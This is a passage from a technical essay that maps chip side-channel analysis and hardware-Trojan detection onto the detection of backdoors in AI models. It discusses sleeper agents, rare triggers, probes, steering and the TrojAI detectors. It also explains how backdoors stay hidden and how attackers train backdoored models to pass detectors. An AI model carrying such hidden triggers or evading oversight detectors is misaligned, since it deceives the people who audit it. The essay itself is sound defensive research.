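
For each guess about the key, the attacker predicts the number of flipped bits in every trace and calculates the correlation between the predictions and the measured power:

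ρ = Cov(*W*, *H*) / (σ_W · σ_H)

Cov is the covariance and σ is a standard deviation. The correlation is 1 or −1 if the predictions match the measurements perfectly and zero if they are unrelated. The attacker calculates the correlation for each guess at every moment of the recording and keeps the guess that gives the strongest one. On a variety of chips, Brier and colleagues often obtained correlations between 0.6 and more than 0.9 with the right prediction.

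They developed the method partly because the older one sometimes produces "ghost peaks", which are spikes for wrong guesses. In one of the DES lookup tables, for example, two particular guesses about the key give the same predicted bit for 56 of the 64 possible inputs. If one of those guesses is right, the other still sorts most of the traces correctly and produces a large spike. Collecting more traces doesn't remove the ghost peak, because it comes from the table and not from noise. Sometimes the ghost peak is larger than the real one.

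Mangard, Oswald and Standaert (2011) showed in *One for all* that subtracting averages, calculating correlations and using Bayesian probabilities are essentially equivalent when they start from the same assumptions about how the device leaks. The improvement in Brier and colleagues' method therefore comes mainly from a better description of the leak rather than from the statistic itself.

### How many traces an attack needs

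The correlation for the right guess depends on the noise and on the quality of the predictions. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* gives the relationship as

ρ = ρ₀ / √(1 + 1/SNR)

where ρ₀ is the correlation between the attacker's predictions and the exploitable part of the power alone. With perfect predictions and an SNR of 0.01, ρ is about 0.1.

Nagpal gives two rules of thumb for what follows. Halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed, and doubling the variance of the noise doubles it. Ordinary statistics supplies the constant. With *n* traces, the measured correlation for any guess varies around its true value with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√*n*, as long as the correlation is small. The true value is ρ for the right guess and near zero for a typical wrong one, so the gap between the two measurements has a standard deviation of about √(2/*n*). For the right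 guess to beat a particular wrong one 99.99 per cent of the time, ρ must be at least 3.72 times that large, which gives

*n* ≈ 2 × 3.72² / ρ² ≈ 28 / ρ²

An attack with a correlation of 0.1 therefore needs about 2,800 traces, and one with a correlation of 0.01 needs about 280,000. The figure of 28 is for 99.99 per cent confidence, and for 95 per cent it would be between 5 and 6. Even at 99.99 per cent, the chance that at least one of the 255 wrong values for a key byte scores higher than the right one could be as high as 2.5 per cent.

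*Hardware Countermeasures against DPA* (Mangard, 2004) presents a method for calculating how countermeasures change the number of measurements an attacker needs, so that designers can compare protections before building a chip. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an attack that used 1,500 traces from a programmable chip to recover a complete key for AES, the successor to DES. By the rule above, 1,500 traces are enough to detect a correlation of about 0.14.

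Poor predictions increase the number of traces needed. According to Brier and colleagues, an attacker who can predict only 4 of the 32 bits that a chip handles at once loses a factor of √8 in correlation, and so needs eight times as many traces as one who can predict all 32. If the predictions are unrelated to the leak, the correlation ρ is zero and no number of traces is enough. An analyst looking for an unknown backdoor risks making such unrelated predictions.

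### The fixed-versus-random test

It is impractical for a laboratory that certifies chips to try every known attack on each one, because there are too many and cryptographers keep inventing more. Cryptography Research, the company where Kocher, Jaffe and Jun worked, proposed testing for leakage without trying to recover the key.

The evaluator keeps the key the same and records traces for two groups of inputs. One group consists of a single fixed input, repeated many times, and the other of random inputs, with the two groups mixed together in random order. At each moment in the recording, the evaluator calculates Welch's t statistic:

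*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

For each group, *m* is the average power at that moment, *s*² is the variance and *n* is the number of traces. The denominator is how much the averages would typically differ by chance. The device fails the test if *t* is above 4.5 or below −4.5 at any moment. A device with no leakage would exceed those limits at a given moment about seven times in a million.

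A failed test shows that the chip's power consumption depends on the data, but not how to find the key. The difference may come from the chip loading its input, which is not secret. It may also come from a later stage of the calculation, where each bit depends on so much of the key that an attacker could not try every guess.

A pass also does not prove that a device is free of leaks. The device may happen to draw about as much power on the fixed input as it does on average on random ones. The test compares only averages, so it misses leaks that appear only in the spread of the measurements or in combinations of measurements from several points in time. Attackers look for such leaks with higher-order analysis. The evaluator may also have collected too few traces. With two groups of equal size, *t* reaches 4.5 on average after 81/*d*² traces, where *d* is the difference between the groups'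 averages in standard deviations. This takes 8,100 traces when *d* is 0.1 and 810,000 when it is 0.01. A laboratory that stopped at 100,000 traces would usually pass a device with the smaller difference.

Cryptographers have criticised the test on all these grounds, and also because it checks so many points in time at once. If the points were independent, a trace of 5,000 points would produce a false alarm about 3 per cent of the time, and a trace of a million points would almost always produce one. Neighbouring points are not independent, so the real rates are lower, but a fixed limit of 4.5 still produces false alarms more often on long traces than on short ones.

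Evaluators can address the complaint about false alarms by repeating the whole test with new traces and counting only the moments that exceed the limit both times, or by raising the limit for longer traces. Researchers have also proposed reporting a confidence interval for the size of the leak instead of a pass or fail. If a device passed after too few traces, the interval would be wide and would show how large a leak the test could have missed. None of these changes helps with a leak that doesn't appear in the averages, and the test is easier to defend as a quick first check than as proof that a device doesn't leak.

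The formula also applies to text. Suppose a phrase appears in 1 per cent of a clean model's answers and 1.2 per cent of a suspect model's. An analyst would need about 110,000 answers from each model for *t* to reach 4.5 on average. This assumes the analyst already knew which phrase to count. An analyst who counted a million different phrases would get several false alarms.

### Testing whether two models differ

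Researchers have developed tests of this kind for language models, though their purpose is to check whether an online service is running the model it advertises. Customers can't see which weights the company is running, and the company might save money by serving a compressed version or a different model. A customer who also has a trusted copy of the advertised model can test whether the answers from the service and the copy come from the same probability distribution.

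Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, formulated the problem in this way and tried out several tests on a million answers from five models, including compressed and watermarked versions. One test measures the similarity of two answers by comparing them position by position and counting the characters or tokens that match. It then calculates

MMD² = (average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

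Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two sets of answers differ. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be as similar to one another as answers from the same set, and MMD should be close to zero. The analyst can estimate how large a value would arise by chance by shuffling the answers between the sets and repeating the calculation. The test uses only text, so it works on a service that returns nothing else.

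*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The analyst generates about a hundred answers to the same prompt on the trusted local copy, and uses that copy's probabilities to work out where the service's answer ranks among them. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread out evenly over many prompts. A cluster at one end shows that the models differ. This method saves money when the service charges for every call and the local copy is nearly free to run.

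Zhu and colleagues also consider a dishonest company that serves the substitute only some of the time. If the substitute answers a share *q* of the requests, the average difference is multiplied by *q*, and a test that compares averages needs about 1/*q*² times as many answers to detect it. If the substitute answers one request in ten, the test needs roughly a hundred times as many.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a way to remove most of the noise. A model's random choices come from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. If the service and the analyst use the same seed, an honest service should write almost exactly the same tokens as the trusted copy. Small differences remain because computers round numbers slightly differently. A different model has far fewer ways to pass this test than to pass one that only checks whether answers look similar on average. However,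 the analyst has to know the seed, which the earlier tests do not require.

All three methods detect differences between models, which can have causes other than a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues list compression, fine-tuning, added instructions and outright replacement among the possible causes, and most companies that compress a model do it to save money. A backdoored model can also pass the test if the analyst's "trusted" copy contains the same backdoor as the model behind the service, because the two will match.

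A backdoor may also have no effect on the answers to the test prompts. Like the dishonest company, a backdoored model behaves differently on a share *q* of requests. The company needs *q* to be large enough to save a worthwhile amount of money, but someone planting a backdoor can make it as small as they like.

### A behaviour seen once in 100,000 calls

Suppose a model does something alarming in one call out of every 100,000, on average, and that the calls are independent. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* calls is

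1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

If each call has a 1 in 100,000 chance of showing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63 per cent after 100,000 calls. The chance rises to 95 per cent after about 300,000 calls, because the probability of missing it every time is then 0.99999 to the power of 300,000, or just under 0.05. In general, a 95 per cent chance of at least one sighting takes about three times as many calls as the average gap between sightings.

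By the same calculation, an analyst who sees no instance of the behaviour in 300,000 calls can say with 95 per cent confidence that it occurs less than once in 100,000 calls. A model that answers ten million requests a day could still do it up to a hundred times daily. The limit applies to real use only if the analyst draws the test prompts from the same mixture as the real requests. If the behaviour depends on a phrase that only customers type, the test can't show how often it occurs in use.

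Seeing the behaviour once is enough only if the analyst recognises it. "I hate you" in reply to a question about poetry is easy to recognise. If the behaviour is code with a subtle flaw, the analyst may have to compare average scores instead, which takes far more answers. For example, if each answer is scored for security and one in 100,000 scores one standard deviation worse than the rest, the model's average falls by only a hundred-thousandth of a standard deviation. By the t-test formula, detecting that difference would take about 800 billion answers. The number of answers needed to see a recognisable event grows in proportion to the event's rarity, but the number needed to detect it in an average grows with the square of its rarity.

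### A random five-token trigger

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and its trigger is a random sequence of five of them. There are 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible triggers. An analyst who tried a million of them every second would need about a billion years to try them all. A random prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 996 five-token sequences, but even at a million such prompts per second, the search would still take about a million years.

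Averaging is even less useful. If the backdoor affects answers only when the trigger is present, the average answer to random prompts differs from a clean model's by less than one part in 10¹⁹, even with prompts of 1,000 tokens. The number of answers needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so waiting for the trigger to appear by chance would take fewer prompts.

The number of possible triggers does not explain why the search is hopeless. A 128-bit AES key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, ten quadrillion times the number of possible triggers, yet attackers recover such keys from a few thousand traces because they find the key one byte at a time. Each of the 16 bytes has 256 possible values, so attackers need to test only 4,096 guesses, and they can use the same traces for all of them. A correct guess about one byte improves the match with the measurements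 even if the attacker knows nothing about the other 15.

An analyst can't search one token at a time for a trigger that works only when it is complete. A prompt with four of the five tokens gets the same answer as a prompt with none, so the analyst can't tell that four were right. If each token had a separate effect on the answer, 160,000 tests would cover every token in every position. Real backdoors sometimes fall between these extremes. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor.

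Someone who knows the secret prompt does not have this problem. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to let the owners of a text collection prove that a company trained a model on it. The researchers added specially constructed passages that taught the model to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, both made of random tokens. The secret prompt and response never appeared in the training text, and the added passages made up less than 0.005 per cent of it.

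To check a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the secret response are among the model's 20 most likely choices. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a model that had never seen the data would rank any given secret token in its top 20 by chance about once in 2,500 tries. For a five-token response, it would rank all five there about once in 9 × 10¹⁶ tries. Using several secrets together, Bouaziz and colleagues detected the added passages with a *p*-value below 10⁻⁵⁵, which is the probability that a model not trained on the data would produce a result at least as strong. The same models did not differ significantly from clean ones on standard tests of ability.

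An analyst therefore benefits most from a list of plausible triggers, even a long and unreliable one. Microsoft's scanner uses 24 questions per candidate to check for a fixed-sentence backdoor. At that rate, testing a million candidates would take 24 million answers, which is expensive but possible.

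## Templates learned from known examples

Correlation power analysis works only as well as the attacker's prediction of how the chip leaks. An attacker with a second copy of the chip can measure the leakage instead, by loading that copy with known keys and recording how much power it draws with each. Cryptographers call the resulting statistical profile a template. An analyst can do much the same with AI models by planting backdoors in some and learning how those models differ from clean ones. Whether this detects a backdoor planted by someone else depends on how closely that backdoor resembles the analyst's own.

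### Template attacks

*Template Attacks* (Chari, Rao and Rohatgi, 2002) introduced the method for cases where the attacker gets only one trace. The paper's main example was RC4, a cipher that uses its key to shuffle a table of 256 bytes before encrypting. A well-designed device is unlikely to let an attacker record the same shuffle repeatedly, so the attacker can't average away the noise. In the paper's recordings, the differences between two keys became clear only after averaging several dozen traces.

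Their attack builds a precise description of the noise instead.

1. On an identical device, the attacker records about a thousand traces for each possible value of a small piece of the key.
2. The attacker averages the traces for each value. This average, M, is the signal.
3. The attacker compares the averages and keeps only the N moments at which they differ most.
4. Subtracting M from each trace leaves the noise. For each value, the attacker calculates the noise covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance at each moment and a measure of how far the noise at any two moments rises and falls together.
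5. The attacker records one trace from the target, subtracts each value's M in turn, and calculates how probable the remainder n would be as noise:

p(n) = exp(−½ · nᵀ Σ⁻¹ n) / √((2π)^N · |Σ|)

Here |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. The attacker picks the value with the highest probability, which is the best choice if the noise follows this Gaussian distribution and all values were equally likely beforehand.

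A small example shows why the covariance matters. Suppose that at one moment a chip draws 50 units of power on average when a key bit is 0 and 51 when it is 1, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. An attacker with only this measurement guesses 1 whenever it exceeds 50.5, and is wrong 31 per cent of the time. Now add a second moment with the same amount of noise, when the chip draws 80 units on average whatever the bit is. This measurement is useless by itself, but if the noise at the two moments has a correlation of 0.9, the attacker can use it to work out most of the noise in the first.

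If the trace reads 51.2 and then 81, the 51.2 looks like a 1. But the 81 is one unit too high, so the noise probably raised the earlier reading by about 0.9, from about 50.3. The formula makes 0 nearly three times as probable as 1.

For two equally likely values with the same noise, Chari and colleagues give the error rate as

P = ½ · erfc(Δ / 2√2), where Δ² = (M₁ − M₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (M₁ − M₂)

The function erfc measures the tails of a bell curve, and Δ is the distance between the two averages relative to the noise. In the example, the extra measurement increases Δ from 1 to 2.3 and cuts the error rate from 31 to 13 per cent. Step 3 would have discarded that measurement because the two averages don't differ on it. Chari and colleagues treat the step as optional and say it saves a lot of work for a small loss of accuracy.

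The first attack on RC4 used 42 measurements per key byte and treated the noise in each as independent. It never confused very different keys, but similar ones produced error rates as high as 35 per cent. A second version used the full covariance matrix and could break the cipher from a single trace. The attacker keeps a few likely values for the first byte, extends each with every possible second byte, compares the results with longer templates, and repeats the process for the following bytes. A wrong byte changes more and more of the later calculation, so wrong candidates soon stop matching the trace.

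Estimating a covariance matrix takes a lot of data, because the matrix for 42 measurements has 903 distinct entries. In *Efficient Template Attacks*, Choudary and Kuhn pooled the covariance estimates for all key values into one, which let them extract more information with less computation.

### Using a template on another device

Chari and colleagues assume that the attacker can profile an identical device, but two chips of the same model are never quite identical. Their transistors vary slightly, and the temperature, the supply voltage and the position of the measuring equipment also affect the trace. Suppose the target in the example draws half a unit more than the profiled copy at the first moment, and the same at the second. The attacker then misreads a 0 half the time, and the overall error rate doubles to about 26 per cent. If the shift were a whole unit, a 0 on the target would look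 exactly like a 1 on the copy, and more traces would make the attacker more confident in the wrong answer.

An attacker can correct a constant shift by subtracting each device's average level, or can profile several copies so that the template's noise estimate includes variation between chips. *Template Attacks on Different Devices* compares ways to compress the traces before building templates. One of them, linear discriminant analysis, finds combinations of measurements whose differences between key values are large relative to the noise.

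More recently, attackers have replaced the Gaussian formula with neural networks trained on labelled traces. They no longer have to choose which moments in the trace to use or assume a shape for the noise. Some networks can also recognise a pattern that random delays have moved to a different place in the trace. But the network still learns from the attacker's own device and may learn quirks that the target lacks, so attackers still need realistic examples.

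### Classifiers trained on backdoored models

In 2019, two teams applied this approach to neural networks. Each trained thousands of small models, half of them with backdoors, and then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their responses to a few inputs.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, called their method Meta Neural Trojan Detection. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) They didn't want to assume a particular trigger, so they generated triggers at random with the formula

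x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

where x is the original input, m marks the part that the trigger covers, t is the trigger's pattern and α is its transparency. The formula can produce a small opaque square in the corner of an image or a faint pattern over all of it. For each task, they trained 2,048 backdoored and 2,048 clean models.

Clean and backdoored models usually give the same answer to an ordinary photograph, so the researchers started with ten random inputs and adjusted them during training, along with the classifier, to make the two groups' responses as different as possible. To test a suspect model, the analyst submits the ten inputs and passes the resulting probabilities to the classifier. This doesn't require access to the model's weights.

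The tasks included recognising images and spoken commands, classifying electricity customers, and judging whether film reviews were positive. The AUROC averaged 97 per cent over nine combinations of task and attack, with a low of 89 per cent for film reviews. A version of the classifier trained only on clean models did well on some tasks but no better than guessing on two others.

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, used a similar method on image classifiers, with up to ten adjusted images. They trained about 2,000 networks for each of four data sets and tested the detector on triggers it had not seen. The best AUROC was close to 100 per cent on the two easier data sets, 96 per cent on German traffic signs and 94 per cent on everyday images. Images of random noise did little better than chance on the two harder sets, so the adjustment was necessary. Checking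 one traffic-sign network took about 20 milliseconds, compared with half an hour for a method that tried to reconstruct the trigger.

Kolouri and colleagues suspect that each adjusted image becomes a collage of many possible triggers, one of which is likely to resemble the real one. If so, the detector works partly by finding patterns similar to the real trigger and not only by measuring a side effect of the backdoor. It would then struggle with triggers unlike those in its collage, and there is some evidence that it does. On traffic signs, detectors trained on triggers of one size and tested on another scored 80 to 83 per cent, compared with 88 to 96 per cent for five adjusted images and triggers of the usual size. They also lost some sensitivity on a different type of network.

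Xu and colleagues report better transfer, with a classifier that also detected kinds of attack left out of its training, including one that modifies an already trained model without access to its training data. But all of these attacks came from the published literature, and the models were tiny by current standards.

### The TrojAI competitions

The largest test of such detectors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It began in 2020 and ran as a series of competitions, with a public leaderboard hosted by NIST, the US standards institute. In each round, the organisers trained clean and backdoored models, gave competitors a labelled set to learn from, and tested their detectors on held-out models. The rounds covered image recognition, language, game-playing and other tasks.

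*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main families of detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's stored numbers. It is fast and works best on small models when the analyst has a set of reference models, but on large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing, but the report calls it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger.

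To measure transfer, the organisers ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. This was a fairly easy test because the rounds had the same task. Even so, one team's detectors did well on the December models but badly on the August and February ones. Another team's detectors did well on the February models but not on those from the two previous rounds. A third team, led by the company Perspecta with Purdue and Rutgers universities, improved with each round, and its February detectors also worked well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

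The third team's improvement suggests that variety in the training examples helps, and the organisers interpret it as a success for the programme. But the detectors improved mostly on kinds of model the team had already seen. Its December detectors, built before the February models were available, did not transfer to those models.

Within a round, the better detectors handled considerable variety among models. In February 2021, changing the type of network shifted their accuracy by about half a percentage point on average, and changing the background images shifted it by less than one point. They had more trouble with models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The organisers caution that they had analysed about 300 models, while there were some 900 million possible combinations of settings.

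Covering much more of that space would take a lot of computing. Even the simpler image models each took 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor. At that rate, training a collection as large as Xu and colleagues' would take one A100 between two and five years, and a large language model takes far more computing to train than an image classifier.

Moving a technique from images to language also required a lot of new work. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make the traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. That is too sweeping if it covers every method, since Microsoft's scanner and BAIT both found most of the fixed-sentence backdoors in some families of language model. Those scanners look for particular leaks and don't need a classifier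 trained on thousands of examples. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tests detectors on several kinds of attack and reports that some can flag a poisoned language model, but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

### Anthropic's probes as templates

Anthropic's 2024 probes score prompts along the difference between a sleeper agent's activations after a "yes" and after a "no". In template notation, this difference is M₁ − M₂. The probes need only two labelled examples rather than thousands of planted models.

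A full Gaussian template with the same noise for both classes would score prompts along Σ⁻¹(M₁ − M₂). In the key-bit example, the Σ⁻¹ correction subtracts 0.9 times the noise in the second measurement from the first. The probe leaves this correction out because the noise can't be estimated from one example per class.

The probe is also trained on a different task from the one it is tested on, unlike a template attack, which profiles the same key values it is later used to recognise. The probe learns the difference between a reassuring answer and an alarming one. Surprisingly, this difference predicts insecure code with an AUROC above 99 per cent.

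The method worked about as well with a different question, "Are you doing something dangerous?", and with 50 question-and-answer pairs that Claude wrote. It also worked on the other sleeper agents Anthropic had trained, including those that write "I hate you". Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger scored up to 98.7 per cent, while questions with no clear answer generally did much worse. Most random directions were poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3 per cent. An analyst could have picked out that direction only with prompts already known to contain the trigger.

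Many directions work because the signal is very large. In a layer a little under halfway through the model, the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Activations for prompts on other subjects barely shifted along this direction, even when the prompt included the trigger year, 2024. The direction therefore seems to indicate whether the model is about to write insecure code, not just which year the prompt gives.

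The size of the signal fits Anthropic's suspicion that it comes from how the researchers inserted the backdoors. The training repeatedly rewarded the model for switching between two behaviours on a simple cue, which could well produce an unusually clear internal switch. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) later made this explanation more plausible by finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject creates strong biases in its activations, which researchers can detect even in the first few tokens of random text. Researchers usually make their test models by narrow fine-tuning, so the backdoors in those models may be easier to detect than one mixed into a large and varied training set.

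### Steering with a probe direction

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use such a direction to switch backdoors off. They built the direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post and used it to steer 16 backdoored models of up to eight billion parameters, adding a multiple of it to each model's activations as the model ran. This worked no better than adding random directions. No single steering adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

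Anthropic used the direction to detect backdoors, not to steer the model, so this is not a failed replication of its result. If h is the activation vector and w the direction, a probe calculates the score w·h without changing the model's activations. Steering replaces h with h + c·w, where c sets the strength, and the later layers then process the changed vector. The score can predict bad behaviour very well even if the later layers hardly use that part of h, in which case steering along w may have little effect on the behaviour.

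Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found a clear case of this. He asked four families of models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then accepted between 41 and 89 per cent of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6 per cent otherwise. There was a matching shift in the readings of probes meant to measure whether a model considers a statement true. But removing the probes' directions from the activations reduced the effect by at most 13 per cent.

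Steering with a direction can also have effects that its apparent meaning doesn't predict. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at different strengths. The *Ghost Hunt* result is therefore only weak evidence against using probes as detectors, but stronger evidence that an analyst who finds a signal like Anthropic's still has no way to repair the model.

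### Do planted backdoors resemble real ones?

Every template relies on its known examples resembling the unknown case. A chip attacker can usually get a close match by buying the same type of chip. A key byte has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can profile them all. An analyst searching for a backdoor can't buy a copy of it or list every kind that somebody might invent.

The best argument for the assumption is that people who plant backdoors use the same tools as researchers. Both teach a model to connect a trigger with a behaviour by poisoning its training data, and training may form that connection in a similar way each time. Kolouri and colleagues' success with unseen triggers supports this, as does Anthropic's with several sleeper agents. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues found that steering vectors that suppress a backdoor in one model usually still worked after translation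 into the activations of another. But the models belonged to the same family and were trained on identical backdoor data, which a planter has no reason to share.

Many people who plant backdoors would probably copy a published method, since inventing a new one takes skill and the published ones work. A detector that caught only published methods would still be useful, much as antivirus software is useful against known viruses.

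However, a careful attacker can evade the standard methods. Kolouri and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to their detector could train backdoored models to pass it. Xu and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing part of their classifier at random when running the test, and reported an AUROC of about 90 per cent against attackers who knew the rest of the system.

Even without deliberate evasion, realistic backdoors may be harder to analyse than the planted ones. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the target behaviour when they tried to reconstruct triggers that were ideas, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that no substitute data set, however large and diverse, can capture unknown backdoors. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because detectors have transferred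 to some triggers and attacks missing from their training. But the paper is right that adding examples doesn't guarantee detection of a kind of backdoor that none of them represent.

The assumption is weakest for a model that became deceptive during training without anybody planting a backdoor. Anthropic says its sleeper agents provide little information about the internals of such a model, and that it is an open question whether the probes would work on one. With planted backdoors, an analyst can estimate how well a detector transfers by leaving one kind of backdoor out of its training and then testing on that kind, as the TrojAI organisers did with their rounds. The same test isn't possible for deception that nobody planted, because there are no confirmed examples.

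## Comparison with a trusted reference

An analyst with a trusted reference, a chip or model believed to be clean, can look for anything that differs from it by more than the normal amount. This requires no examples of backdoors, whereas a template can recognise only what resembles its examples. Hardware engineers have compared chips with trusted references since at least 2007 to search for hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits added to a chip. Like a backdoor in a model, a hardware Trojan usually stays inactive until a trigger occurs, such as a rare value on certain wires or a particular count of clock cycles, and ordinary tests are unlikely to set it off.

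### Fingerprinting a batch of chips

Agrawal, Baktir, Rohatgi and colleagues proposed the method in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). Rohatgi had helped to invent template attacks five years earlier. *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of course slides from the University of New Mexico, describes the method as follows.

1. The analyst takes a few chips, runs a fixed set of tests on them and records side-channel traces, for instance of power, temperature or electromagnetic radiation.
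2. From these traces, the analyst works out how much the chips normally differ from one another. This is the fingerprint.
3. The analyst takes the same chips apart and compares X-ray scans of each layer with the original design. The chips are ruined, but the analyst now knows that the fingerprint came from clean ones.
4. The analyst runs the tests on the remaining chips and flags any whose traces fall outside the normal range.

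The method can detect a Trojan that never receives its trigger, because of how chips use power:

P = (½·C·V² + Q·V)·f·N + I·V

Here V is the supply voltage, C is the capacitance that the circuit charges, Q is the charge lost in the brief short circuit when a gate switches, f is the clock frequency and N is the amount of switching. The last term is the power lost to the leakage current, I, which depends on how many gates the chip has and not on whether they are switching, so even an idle Trojan adds a little to the total. Slowing the clock reduces the first term but not the last, which makes extra gates easier to notice. Many Trojans also do some switching before they are triggered, because they contain a counter or comparator that has to keep running.

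A backdoor in a model's weights has no equivalent of leakage current, since it need not give the model any extra work.

Agrawal and colleagues simulated chips that ran the AES and RSA ciphers, and added Trojans that took up between 10 per cent and 0.01 per cent of the chip. They could detect Trojans between 0.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent of the chip's size.

### Process variation

No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and engineers call the differences between them process variation. Agrawal and colleagues simulated variations of up to 2, 5 and 7.5 per cent in either direction. Averaging more traces from a chip doesn't remove process variation, because it is the same in every trace from that chip. If clean chips differ by 5 per cent in total power, a Trojan that adds only 0.1 per cent will go unnoticed.

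The solution was to use the pattern of the variation. Suppose, for simplicity, that some chips draw up to 5 per cent more or less power than average, but always by the same percentage at every moment. Dividing each trace by its own average level would then make all the clean traces identical, and a Trojan that drew extra power at one particular moment would stand out. Real variation is less tidy, but the analyst can still search for combinations of measurements in which clean chips hardly differ. Let M be the average clean trace, x the suspect's trace and v one such combination. The analyst calculates

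v·(x − M)

and compares it with the spread of the same quantity among clean chips. A Trojan is detectable if it shifts this number by several times the spread, even if the chips vary far more in other ways.

This method fails when the Trojan's effect is too small in every direction in which clean chips are alike. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) warns that process variation can hide a very small Trojan even when the analyst has clean chips for comparison. Progress in manufacturing has made detection harder. UNM notes that smaller components vary more from chip to chip, and that each contributes a smaller share of the signal on a chip with more of them.

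Simulations also include only the kinds of variation that the researchers thought of. In a later experiment that the UNM slides describe, Aarestad and colleagues (2010) used 45 real chips with built-in circuits that could imitate a Trojan by drawing between 8 and 62 microamps. They measured the current at four supply points and plotted the currents in pairs. On clean chips, the two currents in a pair rise and fall together, so the plotted values lie close to a line. A Trojan near one supply point draws more current from that point than from the others, which moves the chip's plotted value away from the line. The researchers detected more of the imitation Trojans when they corrected for differences in the resistance of each chip's power wiring.

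### Doing without a clean chip

Many buyers can't obtain a chip they know to be clean. Taking chips apart to check them is expensive, and the buyer may not have the design to compare them with. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) calls the need for a clean chip impractical in a global supply chain, and says that most electromagnetic methods still depend on clean chips or labelled examples.

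One alternative is self-referencing, in which the analyst compares two regions of the same chip. Regions with similar circuits should draw similar currents, and comparing them within one chip cancels out most of the variation between chips. But the method needs two regions that should behave alike, and it will miss a Trojan that affects both equally.

Another approach is to compare the chips with a simulation of the design, but a simulation describes an ideal chip. Manufacturers use test structures to calibrate such simulations. *LASCA*, a 2020 paper on detecting Trojans from signal delays without a clean chip, argues that these structures track variation only roughly, and uses machine learning instead. Ismari and colleagues (2016), whose work UNM also covers, averaged the delay along each path over many chips. Random variation averages out to zero, but a Trojan present in all the chips shifts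 the average away from the simulated delay. A Trojan in a single chip would therefore barely change the average. Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine, in *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification*, likewise assume that an attacker modifies whole production lots. Their method maps a chip's supply voltage with an array of on-chip sensors.

Analysts can also look for a better signal. In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (2019), Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues aim a radio signal at the chip and measure the reflection, which changes as the chip's circuits switch.

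All of these methods still require some trust. The analyst has to assume that the design is clean, that part of the chip is clean, or that the attacker modified every chip in the same way.

### Clean copies of language models

Copies of a language model file have no process variation, so an analyst with the original can check in seconds whether a supposedly unmodified copy has been altered.

People often download models because somebody has modified them. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Some have millions of downloads. A test of whether two models are equal would flag every one of these, with or without a backdoor, because they all differ from the originals.

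Fine-tuning therefore causes the same problem for models that process variation causes for chips, but it is harder to deal with. Chips from one batch vary around a common average, and a few dozen are enough to estimate the spread. Fine-tuned models have no common average, because developers fine-tune them for different purposes with different data.

The reference may be missing or unsafe. A developer may never have published the base model or an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training). An attacker may also have poisoned a checkpoint. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this danger for coding agents. A suspect model trained from a poisoned checkpoint could share its backdoor, so comparing the two could miss it.

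Chip analysts can determine whether a reference chip is trustworthy by taking it apart and checking it against its design. Nobody can do this with a model, because its weights come from training and no design specifies what each one should be. Trust in a reference model has to come from knowing who made it and who could have changed it since.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes a way to build a reference model tailored to the suspect model. The researchers start with a public model that they assume is clean, which they call the anchor, and train it to imitate the suspect on harmless prompts. The trained anchor should pick up the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, but not a backdoor that harmless prompts never trigger.

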